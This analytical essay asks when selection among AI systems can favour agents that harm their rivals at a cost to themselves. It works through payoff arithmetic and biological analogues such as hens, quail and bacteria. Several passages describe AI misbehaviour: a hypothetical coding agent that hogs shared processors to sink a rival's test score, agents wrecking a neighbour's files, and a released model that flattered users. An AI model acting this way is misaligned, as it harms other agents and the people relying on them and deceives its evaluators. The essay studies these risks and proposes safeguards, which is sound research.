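# Channels through which AI systems can affect competitors' payoffs

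## Payoffs, selection and the meaning of a channel

People and software constantly choose among AI systems. A developer trains several versions of a model and releases one, a customer drops one assistant for another, and a company copies the instructions of whichever automated agent earned the most. Over many rounds, these choices shape what AI systems are like, much as breeding shapes animals. Biologists have asked for decades when this kind of selection can favour individuals that harm others at a cost to themselves. For AI systems, the answer depends largely on whether there is a channel, meaning a route by which one system can affect another's results.

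Suppose a developer wants to keep one of two coding agents, A and B. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps on its own. The developer gives each agent a copy of the same broken program on a separate machine, allows an hour for repairs, and counts how many of 100 tests each repaired program passes. A's program passes 80 and B's passes 82, so the developer keeps B. A could not have lowered B's score by anything it did in that hour.

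Now the developer repeats the trial with both agents on one machine, where each has its own copy of the program but they share processors. A spends part of the hour on pointless calculations that slow the machine. That leaves A less time for its own repair, and it passes 78. B, short of processor time, passes 70, so the developer keeps A.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | The result that selection reads for an agent, such as a score, a profit, a rating or a share of users | A's count of tests passed |
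| Selection | Any process that keeps, copies or expands some agents and drops others according to their payoffs | The developer keeps whichever agent passes more tests |
| Selection pool | The set of agents that selection compares with one another; N is its size | A and B, so N = 2 |
| Rival | Another agent in the same selection pool | B is A's rival |
| Counterpart | An agent one deals with directly, who may or may not be a rival | An ungraded agent that reviews A's code |
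| Channel | A route by which one agent's action changes another agent's payoff | The shared processors |
| Spite | Harming another at a net cost to one's own absolute payoff | A gives up 2 passes and B loses 12 |
| By-product harm | Harm that follows from an act which raises the actor's own absolute payoff | A runs its tests on every processor core and passes 84, while B slips to 76 |
| Absolute performance | An agent's own payoff | A's 78 |
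| Relative performance | An agent's payoff compared with that of its rivals | A's lead of 8 |

### Spite, selfishness and by-product harm

Many biologists would not call A's slowdown spite, because A won the contest by it despite losing two passes. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) count all of an act's effects on the actor's number of surviving offspring, including any benefit from weakening its competitors. In a well-mixed population of N individuals, the actor gets about 1/N of the relief from competition. If that benefit outweighs the actor's loss, they class the act as selfish. Other biologists still call such acts spite but qualify the word. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* uses "strong" spite for acts that lower the actor's own fitness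 and "weak" spite for harmful acts that raise it.

The definition in the table considers only the effect on scores, before the developer makes any comparison. The slowdown is spite under this definition because A's score fell. Selection depends instead on whether the comparison then makes up for that loss.

Spite can also mean a psychological motive. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, treat spite as harm that is an end in itself, and distinguish it from punishment, which uses harm to change what the target does later. In their game, a participant could give up as many as ten points, and each point given up removed three from an anonymous partner. Someone who gave up all ten would finish ten points poorer but gain twenty relative to the partner. The 346 participants leaned towards generosity overall. Macé,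 DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, likewise define spite in AI systems as an intrinsic drive to frustrate what other agents want. But selection depends on payoffs, and a standing instruction to occupy every processor would have served A just as well as malice, so spite in the table's sense is behaviour that does not require a motive.

By-product harm arises more easily, because the actor profits directly. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game for language models that illustrates this. Each player either contributes one unit to a common pot or keeps it, and the game doubles the pot and splits it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. In a group of four, a player who keeps the unit ends up half a unit better off and leaves each of the other three half a unit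 worse off. In a group of 64, the player gains about 0.97 units and each of the others loses about 0.03.

Markets do this on a large scale. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. A typical frontier version, one in the top tenth of available models by capability at launch, loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, even though the model itself has not changed. Newer versions from other firms take four fifths of the lost share.

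In these figures, a selector who judges frontier versions by revenue, an absolute measure, sees a much smaller decline than one who judges them by market share, a relative measure. After a year, the typical frontier version holds about 4 percent of its early share, but the market has grown roughly twelvefold. Among frontier versions still on sale at that point, the median version earns only 8 percent less than before, or 39 percent less under another definition of the frontier.

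Market share is relative, so every sale one version wins reduces the others' shares. Zhang and colleagues attribute almost none of the lost share to price competition, so buyers mostly switch because another model is better. A developer that made its own model worse would send buyers to its rivals. Competition for share can therefore easily harm rivals as a by-product of improving a model, but it offers little opportunity for spite.

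### Who selects AI systems, and on what

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) compare training a single model to the growth of one organism. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. They compare evolution to what happens after training, when developers, consumers and regulators use, copy or ban the finished models.

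OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such a choice. It tests the model on fixed sets of questions, has expert staff try it, runs safety checks, and finally holds a trial with a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025, some of the expert testers thought an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the user trial looked good and OpenAI released the update. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

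Cursor, which makes a coding tool, runs a much faster loop. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company turns users' reactions to the current version of its model into a training signal, adjusts the model, checks it for regressions with test suites, and releases it if the results are good enough. A full cycle takes about five hours.

The candidate models do not interact in either company's procedure. Two answers shown side by side compete for one click, but each model writes its answer without affecting the other's. The comparison is entirely relative, yet there is no channel between the models. Hammond and colleagues describe this as the general situation in 2025, with AI systems "developed and tested in isolation" although they will soon interact.

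Users exert selection by leaving one AI system for another. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed people who use chat assistants and found that 82.4 percent of the 170 who gave complete answers had used two or more in the previous six months. They recruited mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, so the figure describes enthusiasts and probably overstates how freely the general public switches. Application developers can switch even more easily, since on OpenRouter they change models by editing one string of text. Model makers respond to these departures by retiring old versions. Zhang and colleagues found that makers stop serving a version after about sixteen months, when it has little revenue share left.

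Some of this selection is done automatically by routers, software that sends each incoming request to one of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that OpenAI trains continuously on signals such as when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and measured correctness. The router in *OrcaRouter* (2026) is designed to choose the model with the best expected trade-off between quality and cost, and it updates its policy after every request. It keeps a separate statistical estimate for each model, so feedback on one model's answer changes only that model's estimate. Routers may not select very sharply, however. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent methods, including OpenRouter's commercial router, did no better than sending every request to the single best model.

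Operators, the people and companies that run agents, also copy the prompts (the written instructions an agent starts from), tools and settings that work. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) calls a population of such copies a lineage, whether they are deployed instances of one model family or successive versions of one configuration. Two agents built on the same model can therefore be rivals if the operator is choosing which prompts to keep or drop.

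In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents, all running the same model, answered arithmetic problems for pay. The experimenters replaced any agent that went bankrupt with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. Selection acted on the agents even though they never learned the payment rule or that bankruptcy was possible.

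Copying of this sort can be crude. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (2026) examined automatic edits to agents' prompts and tool files, with each edit kept or dropped based on a few trial games. A broken tool file lowered an agent's success rate by about 13 percentage points. With three games per decision, 4 of 9 edits that broke the file passed, about the same rate as edits that left it intact (36 of 87). With ten games, 0 of 12 edits that broke the file passed, compared with 29 of 74 that left it intact. The counts are small, but a process that misses a 13-point loss in an agent's own results is very unlikely to detect a loss of one or two points that the agent causes a rival.

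Of these selectors, developers' usual tests do not measure the payoffs that agents earn in contact with their rivals, and neither do routers that score each answer by itself. The market of Pilgrim and colleagues did not either, because an agent's balance depended on its own answers or its own use of text, and no agent could change another's balance. People who pick a chat assistant for the quality of its answers select in much the same way as the developers.

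Agents can affect how their competitors fare in selection when they are judged on payoffs from a shared setting. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users whose assistants played games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and could copy that peer's choice of model and attitude, selfish or collective. The probability of copying rose with the peer's payoff advantage. Selection was weak, since on their settings a user had about a 73 percent chance of copying a peer with the largest possible advantage, against 50 percent for a peer who did equally well. But each assistant's moves changed the payoffs of the others in its group, and users could copy or abandon the model and attitude behind any of those assistants.

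Their everyday example is an online service that slows down for everybody when too many assistants use it at once. If people adopt whichever assistant gets the most out of such a service, they are selecting on contact, knowingly or not. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, similarly expect that in the market for agents generally, an agent's value to a buyer will depend on which agents other buyers use, and that one type may do well by exploiting another. This forecast comes from economic theory, and no measurements support it yet.

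### The two links

Hammond and colleagues give the standard statement of the worry that competition produces bad character in AI systems. They think it plausible that evolution selected for conflict-prone dispositions in humans, such as vengefulness, aggression, deception and spitefulness towards out-groups, and that training in competitive multi-agent settings could select for similar dispositions in machine-learning systems. They say this might happen if developers select systems on performance relative to other agents, so that one agent's loss becomes another's gain, or if the agents' objectives are opposed from the start, as when several of them have to gain control of a limited resource.

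In a contest over a resource, harm to competitors is mostly a by-product, because the agent benefits from the resource itself. Spite could benefit an agent under relative selection. Macé and colleagues explain that if a training process keeps whichever of several interacting agents has the highest fitness, anything that lowers the others' fitness raises an agent's chance of being kept. They propose selecting on absolute performance wherever candidate models interact. If the developer in the invented case had kept every agent that passed at least 75 tests, A would have survived with the 80 it passed honestly and gained nothing from the slowdown.

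Hammond and colleagues say it is still largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents trained on absolute performance.

A relative comparison is not enough for selection to act on a channel. The action must also change another agent's payoff, and that agent must be a rival. The side-by-side trial is relative, but it fails the first condition because the agents run on separate machines and cannot harm each other. The second condition would fail if the developer left B on its own machine and put A on a shared one with another company's agent. The slowdown would harm that agent just as much, but A would still drop to 78, B would stay at 82, and the developer would keep B. Even when both conditions hold, the harm must be large enough to make up for what the agent loses by causing it, and how large depends on the number of rivals.

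Selection can favour an AI system that lowers its own payoff to harm its competitors only if its actions affect their results and those results are included in the comparison used to decide which systems to keep.

This claim concerns what selection favours, and agents may do harm for other reasons. An operator may order it. Macé and colleagues also point to models that imitate vengeful people, and to lessons from training that carry over badly to new situations. They describe a spiteful disposition that works as a threat, too. Counterparts give way to an agent they believe will accept heavy losses in a fight, which raises its payoff. This threat falls outside the claim, even though the motive is spiteful, because the counterparts need not be rivals and the agent suffers no net loss. If an agent wrecks a neighbour's files on a shared machine, a channel exists, but showing that selection produced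 the behaviour requires evidence about how somebody chose that agent over others.

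## Why costly harm is selected only where it reaches rivals

### The condition

An actor in a selection pool of N agents gives up c of its own payoff to harm one other agent. The harmed agent loses h, the reach, which is the loss that remains after any defences it has. The harmed agent may not be a rival, because agents share machines and markets with others they are not compared with. The overlap, s, is the probability that the harmed agent is a rival.

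The actor's payoff falls by c. Its rivals together lose h if the harmed agent is one of them and nothing otherwise, which comes to s·h on average. There are N − 1 rivals, so the average rival loses s·h/(N − 1). The actor gains ground on the average rival only if that loss exceeds its own:

s·h/(N − 1) > c

A selector could also compare each agent with the average of the whole pool, including the actor. Both sides of the inequality then shrink by the same factor, so the threshold does not change.

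The table works this out for an act that costs the actor 2 and takes 10 from whoever it hits.

| Agents in the pool (N) | Overlap (s) | Who loses 10 | Loss to the average rival | Does the harm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | One rival | 2.5 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | One rival | 1.1 | No |
| 5 | 0.5 | One agent, a rival half the time | 1.25 | No |
| 10 | 1 | All nine rivals | 10 | Yes |

The harm breaks even in a pool of 1 + s·h/c agents, which is six if the target is certain to be a rival and h and c have these values. In the coding trial, A gave up 2 passes and B lost 12, so the slowdown would have stopped giving A a net advantage in a pool of seven.

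Selection is less likely to favor costly harm in large pools because most of the benefit goes to bystanders. When one agent in a pool of ten harms a single rival, the other eight also gain relative to the victim, without lowering their own payoffs.

If either h or s is zero, the actor gets nothing back, and no positive cost is small enough to change that.

If an act reduces every rival's payoff by h, the average rival also loses h, so the act improves the agent's relative position whenever h exceeds the agent's own loss, c, whatever the size of the pool. In a pool of 1,000, an agent that loses 2 by harming a single rival would have to reduce that rival's payoff by more than 1,998 to improve its relative position. If it could jam a service that all its rivals depend on, reducing each rival's payoff by 3 would be enough.

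All of this assumes that selection is relative.

### Hamilton's negative relatedness and Schaffer's finite populations

Biologists first reached this result through kinship. In 1964, the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton explained altruism by showing that a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to individuals more likely than average to carry that gene. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks recount in *Spite* (2001) that Hamilton at first believed selection could not favour spite. He changed his mind after discussions with George Price, and in 1970 and 1971 he showed that harm can spread if it falls on individuals less likely than average to carry the gene, whose relatedness to the actor is therefore negative.

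The link to N comes from how biologists measure relatedness. They take the share of carriers among the recipients, subtract the share in the whole population, and divide by the actors' share minus the population share. If only the actor carries the gene in a population of N, these shares are 0 for the recipients, 1/N for the population and 1 for the actor. Relatedness is then −1/(N − 1), or −0.25 in a population of five. Under Hamilton's rule, an act spreads if relatedness times the effect on the recipient exceeds the cost to the actor. An act that causes the recipient a loss of 10 therefore spreads if it costs the actor less than −0.25 × −10 = 2.5, the figure in the first row of the table.

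Hamilton did not think selection for costly harm mattered much in nature. In a large population, an actor's relatedness to non-relatives is very close to zero, so selection can favor harming them only if doing so barely reduces the actor's own fitness.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, reached the same conclusion using game theory. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can beat it once everyone uses it. The usual definition assumes an infinite population. Schaffer found that in a finite population, a player using the stable strategy acts to lower its competitors' payoffs as well as to raise its own, and does so more strongly the smaller the population.

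Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, points out that no player ever meets itself, so a lone harmful individual escapes its own harm while everyone else sometimes runs into it. In one of his examples, everyone gets a payoff of 2 from every meeting, except those who meet the newcomer, who get 0. The newcomer averages 2 and the others slightly less. Because doing the damage doesn't lower its own payoff, the newcomer comes out ahead in a population of any finite size. It loses this advantage once there are three of its kind, because they do badly against each other. A large population therefore protects only against harm that lowers the actor's own payoff.

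### Small comparisons inside large populations

An agent can interact with only a few of the agents it is compared with. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, models this with N agents playing in separate games of n players. If an agent harms everyone else in its game by h, the average payoff of all the other agents falls by h multiplied by (n − 1)/(N − 1). With 512 users whose assistants play in groups of four, as in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, that multiplier is 3/511, or about 0.6 percent. In groups of 64, it is about 12 percent.

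Ireland's numerical example has two games with two players each, and everyone normally earns 2. One player switches to a strategy that leaves it with −1 and its opponent with −10. The other three players now average −2, so the switcher does better than their average, even though both players in its game have negative payoffs and the two in the other game still earn 2. Ireland doubts that anyone would copy a bankrupt player, so he adds a requirement that a new strategy must at least break even before it can spread. This blocks the switch to −1, but not a strategy that leaves the switcher with 1 and the opponent with −10. A minimum standard of this kind limits how much of its own payoff an agent can give up to harm others, but an agent can still gain an advantage through harm that requires a smaller sacrifice.

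A population can also be huge while each comparison involves only two individuals. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) starts from the replicator equation, the standard equation for how types spread under selection. In this equation, a type's share grows in proportion to the gap between its average payoff and the population average. Because the population is infinite, harming one opponent does not change the population average, so spite cannot evolve.

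A variant of the model changes one step so that, after two individuals meet, the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's type, with a probability proportional to the difference between their payoffs. An act that lowers the actor's payoff by c and the opponent's by h shifts that difference by h − c in the actor's favour. Selection now favours the act whenever h exceeds c, as in a pool of two.

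The Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource, illustrates this. Two Doves split the resource, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight at a cost. Suppose the resource is worth 1 and a fight costs 2, so that two Hawks end up with −½ each. Under the standard equation, the population settles at half Hawks and half Doves, because Hawks earn less than Doves on average once they exceed half. In a population with 80 percent Hawks, for example, a Hawk averages −0.2 and a Dove 0.1. But when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 1 and the Dove gets 0, so under the pairwise rule the Dove switches. Hawks take over completely, and everyone then earns −½, whereas everyone in a population of Doves would have earned ½.

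Morgan and Steiglitz also mix the two rules, giving the pairwise comparison a weight α between 0 and 1. Selection then favors harm if α·h exceeds c. They simulated 1,000 individuals with a resource worth 0.4 and a loss of 0.6 from fighting. The population settled at 667 Hawks when α was 0 and 815 when it was 0.1. No Doves were left when α was 0.2. They expect α to be small in nature, where an animal's reproduction rarely depends on one opponent.

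A developer of AI systems can set α without meaning to. If agents compete directly and the developer keeps the winner of each match, each selection pool contains only two agents, even if thousands enter. A tournament that never compares agents that have played each other would reduce the overlap between opponents and selection rivals to zero.

Biologists call this the scale of competition. Gardner and West argue in *Spite and the scale of competition* that local competition favours spite, just as it can remove selection for altruism between relatives. Male fig wasps, for example, compete for females inside a single fig. Patel and colleagues cite field evidence that the wasps fight much harder when there are fewer males in the fig.

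### The dispute over the word "spite"

The same arithmetic fits the view of Patel and colleagues that such harm is selfish when the actor's share of the relief from competition makes up for what it loses by acting. They assume a fixed number of places in the next generation, so whatever some individuals lose, others gain. In the pool of five, the actor and its victim lose 12 between them. The actor's fifth of the relief is 2.4, which is more than the 2 it loses by acting. In a pool of ten, its share is only 1.2, so it loses overall. The actor again breaks even in a pool of six. The only difference is that this calculation counts a gain to the actor where the earlier one counted a loss to its rivals.

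On their account, true spite leaves the actor with fewer surviving offspring even after it gains from weaker competition. Selection can favour spite only if the actor singles out individuals less similar to itself, so that more similar ones benefit. They think earlier models went wrong by including the actor among the bystanders who profit from weaker competition, which made part of its own gain look like a benefit to relatives. They reworked a well-known model of "super-territories", in which animals hold more land than they need and so keep others out. They got the same territory size as the original model, inversely proportional to population size, but classed the behaviour as selfish.

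Krupp defended the opposite convention in his 2013 paper *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*. He classifies an act by its direct effects on the actor and the target. He sets aside changes in competition as "the effects of the effects" because they come later and spread thinly over the neighbourhood. Under this convention, costly harm is spite even if the actor eventually benefits. The coding trial uses the same convention, because spite there is judged by scores before any comparison.

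Patel and colleagues note that both ways of counting give the same direction of selection, so the choice of word does not change which agents survive, but it does affect what an investigator looks for. Someone who believes that all spite requires discrimination might check whether agents can recognise copies of themselves, and stop worrying if they cannot. But in a small pool, an agent can be spiteful without that ability, by slowing down every neighbour alike.

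A more practical difficulty is measuring c, because harm that looks wasteful can benefit the actor. Foster and colleagues list several cases that Hamilton himself considered selfish. Shortly before they turn into pupae, some mosquito larvae kill the larvae around them without eating them. This prevents those larvae from eating them when they are helpless pupae. An AI agent that crashes a neighbour's job may similarly be freeing memory it will need an hour later. That would be by-product harm, which selection on absolute performance would also favour.

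### Choosing the victim

The condition uses the average loss across rivals, but many selection processes keep only the best agent. Suppose ten agents compete for one place. A has 80 points, B has 82 and nobody else has more than 70. A gives up 2 points to take 10 from B, which leaves A with 78 and B with 72. The average rival lost only 1.1 points, less than A did, but A wins because B was the only rival ahead of A.

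Under winner-takes-all selection, an agent can win by harming the leader if the harm h exceeds the leader's margin plus the payoff the agent gives up to inflict it, provided the agent stays ahead of everyone else. The size of the pool no longer matters. The lost payoff doesn't deter an agent in second place, which would have been dropped anyway. Harm is much less attractive to an agent that is safely ahead, since it has nothing to gain and could lose the lead by giving up too much payoff. Similarly, if a developer keeps the best five of twenty agents, an agent just below the cut gains most by harming the one just above it.

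Ireland's bankrupt player is the reverse case, because it beat the average but would have lost any contest for first place. Whether harm is selected can therefore depend on whether the selector compares players with the average or with the top player, even when the payoffs are identical.

Agents that recognise their own kind can do better still. Suppose two of ten agents run the same harmful prompt, and each attacks only agents that do not run it. The other eight lose a total of 20, or 2.5 each, which is more than the 2 that each attacker loses by attacking. A single attacker would lose more than its average rival. If the two attacked at random, they would sometimes hit each other, and the threshold would be the same as for one. Foster and colleagues give Hamilton's general result that harm directed only at non-carriers spreads once carriers make up more than c/(c + h) of the population.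 Here c is 2 and h is 10, so the threshold is one sixth. Operators copy prompts for many reasons, so a harmful prompt could pass such a threshold before the harm itself had given it any advantage.

Red fire ant workers with one version of a gene kill queens that lack it. The workers are sterile, so they lose no offspring by killing. *On the Evolution of Harming and Recognition* (Lehmann, Feldman and Rousset, 2009) presents a more general model, in which individuals carry visible markers and harm only those whose markers differ from their own. In the model, costly harm evolved under a wide range of conditions, and often more easily than help based on the same kind of marker.

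Kinship also lets harm spread when the actor loses outright. The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed in 1975 that this can happen if a related third party gains enough from the harm. Honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which makes room for the queen's sons, to whom they are more closely related. Similarly, an AI agent could wreck its own score to bring down the leader, so that another copy of its prompt wins. The agent's own result would violate the condition, but its lineage would survive. The harm would still have to reach a rival of the surviving copy.

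Agents that choose their partners can also change whom their harm reaches. In simulations of fifty agents that learn from their payoffs whom to approach, harmful agents come to seek out harmless ones, while all agents learn to avoid harmful ones. Agents also occasionally copy a peer that earns more. If they compare average payoffs per meeting, costly harm can spread from one individual to the whole population, provided each victim loses enough relative to what the harmful agent loses. If they compare total payoffs, the harm dies out because harmful agents are avoided and have fewer meetings to earn from.

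### Helping a rival

Relative selection penalises help by the same arithmetic. If an agent gives a rival a benefit g, the average rival gains g/(N − 1), so the helper falls behind by that amount even if helping doesn't reduce its own payoff, and by more if it does. Suppose a trade would earn an agent 2 and its partner 10. If the partner is a rival in a pool of five, the average rival gains 2.5, so an agent that wants to survive the comparison should refuse. In a pool of ten it should accept, and if the partner is not a rival it should accept in a pool of any size. Absolute selection would favour the trade in all of these cases.

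Suppose a coding agent finds a fault in a library that the entire pool uses. Reporting it raises every agent's score equally, but the reporting agent's relative standing still drops because it spent time on the report.

Forber and Smead argued in 2014 that the more valuable cooperation becomes, the more a spiteful individual gains on others by refusing to cooperate, which they called an evolutionary paradox. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* restates their model. Individuals meet in pairs, and a prosocial one gives its partner a benefit b. A spiteful one gives up a to withhold the benefit, and its partner gets only the baseline payoff of 1. Spite does better if b exceeds a(N − 1) + 1. Withholding takes b − 1 from the partner, so this condition matches the one at the start of the section, with h = b − 1 and c = a. If a is 0.1, the benefit has to exceed 10.9 in a population of 100, but only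 3.4 in a population of 25.

Krupp describes the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which releases a molecule that gathers iron and benefits its neighbours, as well as toxins that kill them. Theory predicts more of the iron-gathering molecule where competition is global and neighbours are related, and more toxin where competition is local and relatedness is intermediate.

### Where the condition falls short

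Harm may not spread even when the condition is met. An agent first has to behave harmfully, and the cause of that behaviour has to survive copying. The selector also has to be precise enough to detect the advantage.

Harmful agents may also get in each other's way as they multiply. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* adds an extra cost whenever two spiteful individuals meet. With 100 individuals, a benefit of 14 and both costs at 0.1, spite has the advantage only while 31 or fewer of them are spiteful. Without the extra cost, it would have the advantage however many were spiteful.

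Costly harm can also appear without this condition, because it can spread by luck when payoffs barely differ in relative terms. Forber and Smead removed the small-population advantage from their model, so selection never favoured spite. As the benefits of cooperation rose, the cost of spite became trivial by comparison, and the share of simulated populations that spite took over approached one half.

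Macé and colleagues describe four routes by which AI systems could acquire spiteful motives, and only part of one depends on the condition that harm reaches rivals. The table separates two versions of the route in which harm stands in for reward.

| Route to a spiteful motive | Does it need a channel during training or selection? | Must the harmed agent be a rival? | Would selecting on absolute payoff remove it? |
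|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment device: others give way to an agent that seems willing to fight | Yes | No | No |
| Proxy for reward, where the best-placed agent survives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy for reward, where the task itself pays for an opponent's loss | Yes | No | No |
| Imitation of spiteful people | No | No | No |
| Faulty generalisation | No | No | Only if a contest between rivals taught the original lesson |

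A commitment device works only if others can tell what the agent is like. Macé and colleagues cite work in game theory in which selection does not favour concern for others' payoffs, whether kind or hostile, when nobody can observe that concern. Such a device works best in games like Chicken, where one driver's determination to go straight makes swerving the better choice for the other.

When the task itself rewards an opponent's loss, as in any zero-sum game, agents score by harming their opponents, so changing how the developer ranks agents would not help. Macé and colleagues suggest replacing such games with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm.

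A model trained without other agents can still learn, by imitating examples from people, to retaliate when it gains nothing from it. The model will need a channel for affecting others before it can hurt anyone, but the motive can form without one.

Agents can wrongly generalise a useful lesson. People may have evolved a taste for revenge because it deterred attackers, yet in laboratory games they also take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. Macé and colleagues describe how training could produce something similar. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal for ever. No agent betrays another during training, so none carries out the punishment, and an agent whose punishments would be far too harsh scores no worse for it.

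## Selection experiments with and without contact between rivals

### Hens that share a cage

Laying hens kept together peck at each other's feathers, and some go on to kill and eat their cagemates. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* reports that between 22 and 37 percent of crossbred hens with intact beaks died, compared with 2 to 3 percent of hens from the same crosses with trimmed beaks. A hen with a trimmed beak can still peck, but each peck does less damage.

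William Muir's *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) describes an attempt to get the same result by breeding. In 1982 Muir began selecting a line of White Leghorns. He housed each sire family (the offspring of one cock) together in a cage and kept or rejected the family as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, and most of the improvement in survival came by the third. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Much of that increase came from hens living longer, since average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, while the rate of laying rose by about a third.

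For comparison, Muir kept a line of unselected hens, one to a cage. In the sixth generation, 9.1 percent of them died. A hen that lives alone has no cagemate to peck it, so this is roughly the mortality to expect without harm from rivals. Mortality was as low among the selected hens, even though they shared cages, and Muir concluded that trimming their beaks would probably not reduce it further.

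The unselected hens lived alone, so the experiment did not measure how unselected hens in shared cages would have fared in the later years. Better feed or management could have contributed to the fall from 68 percent, although it is hard to attribute such a large change in so few generations to feed.

Muir's 1996 paper compares the group-selected hens with unselected hens. In a popular version of the story, ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, he also bred from the most productive hen in each cage as a rival method. Muir and two co-authors wrote in 2013 that individual selection from the same base population had made survival worse, but they gave no figures. Fahey's thesis, *Neuroendocrine regulation of social stress in two genetic lines*, compares hens bred for group productivity with Dekalb XL, a commercial line whose breeders selected individuals for production,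 but the two lines may differ in much besides the method of selection. The hen trial is therefore good evidence that selecting whole cages can remove harm, but weaker evidence that selecting individuals produced it.

### Indirect genetic effects

Breeders call an animal's heritable influence on the yield of the animals around it an indirect genetic effect. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, model a hen's yield as the sum of her own direct effect and the effects that each of her cagemates has on her. In a cage of n hens, her genes act once on her own yield and n − 1 times on the yields of others:

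total effect = effect on herself + (n − 1) × effect on each cagemate

Suppose a hen in a cage of five has genes that add 10 eggs a year to her own count and reduce each cagemate's count by 4. Her total effect on the cage is 10 − 4 × 4 = −6 eggs a year. A breeder who looks only at each hen's own count sees the extra 10 and breeds from her. Once all the hens carry her genes, each gains 10 eggs a year from her own genes and loses 16 because of her cagemates' genes.

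This is by-product harm because the aggressive hen lays more, which gives her an advantage in a pool of any size. Such harm requires only that hens can reach each other and that the breeder leaves the victims' losses out of the aggressor's record.

According to *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits*, indirect effects, meaning the effects of a hen's genes on her cage mates, make up 33 to 76 percent of the heritable variation in how long hens with intact beaks survive. Harm to cage mates can therefore account for most of the variation available for selection.

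Whether choosing the best individuals helps or backfires depends on how the two kinds of effect go together. When cagemates are unrelated, progress under individual selection is proportional to

direct variance + (n − 1) × covariance

The direct variance measures how much animals differ in their genes' effects on their own yield. The covariance is negative if the animals whose genes do the most for themselves also tend to do the most damage to their neighbours. Each extra cagemate then lowers the sum, and with enough of them it falls below zero, so choosing the best animals makes the next generation worse. This happened in a flour beetle experiment cited by Ellen and colleagues, in which individual selection for larger populations produced smaller ones.

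Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) supply numbers for the formula in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*. Japanese quail also fight and eat each other. For weight at 43 days, the direct variance was 24.6 and the covariance was −1.2. With 16 birds to a cage, the sum is 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6, so individual selection among unrelated birds should make about a quarter of the progress it would make if the birds had no effect on each other. If the covariance had been −1.7, the sum would have been negative, and selecting the heaviest quail would have produced lighter offspring.

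The researchers then bred quail for weight under two housing arrangements. In one, half-siblings shared a cage, and in the other, no two birds in a cage had the same father. Both used the same ranking method, which combined each bird's weight with the weights of its relatives and counted a bird that died before weighing as zero. When relatives lived together, a bird that injured its cagemates lowered its own family's ranking, but when they lived apart, the injuries lowered the recorded weights of other families.

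The quail caged with relatives gained 1.30 grams per round of selection. Those caged with strangers gained 0.13 grams, with a standard error of 0.40, so their true gain could easily have been zero. In the later rounds, fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6 percent of the birds caged with relatives and 8.5 percent of those caged with strangers. That difference is statistically significant but small, and it doesn't show that selection among strangers made the quail more violent than their ancestors.

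Selecting whole families increases inbreeding because fewer families contribute to the next generation. A breeder can instead score each bird by its own yield plus some fraction g of its cagemates' combined yield. The invented hen's genes then change her score by 10 − 16g, so they lower it once g exceeds 0.625. Muir and colleagues calculate that a g of 0.2 achieves nearly as much as selecting whole groups when quail are caged with half-siblings or closer relatives, but that g must be about 0.8 when cagemates are unrelated.

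### Bacteria in broth and in agar

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make colicins, toxins that kill related strains but spare the producer's own. Making them slows the producers' growth. *The Effects of Colicin Production Rates on Allelopathic Interactions* explains that colicins belong to a class of toxins that kill only close relatives competing for the same food and space. The victims are therefore mostly rivals, which leaves the question of who benefits when they die.

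Chao and Levin, in *Structured habitats and the evolution of anticompetitor toxins in bacteria* (1981), compared toxin-producing and sensitive bacteria in two media. In liquid, everything mixes, so when a producer's toxin kills a sensitive cell, the food that cell would have eaten is equally available to the producer and the surviving sensitive cells. The producer grows more slowly because it makes the toxin, but gets no larger share of the food than any other cell.

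In soft agar, a jelly, the bacteria stay put and each grows into a colony of identical cells. A toxin-producing colony kills the sensitive bacteria around it and gets the food in the cleared zone. Chao and Levin found that this food made up for the producers' slower growth, and they suggested that toxin production evolves more readily in structured habitats.

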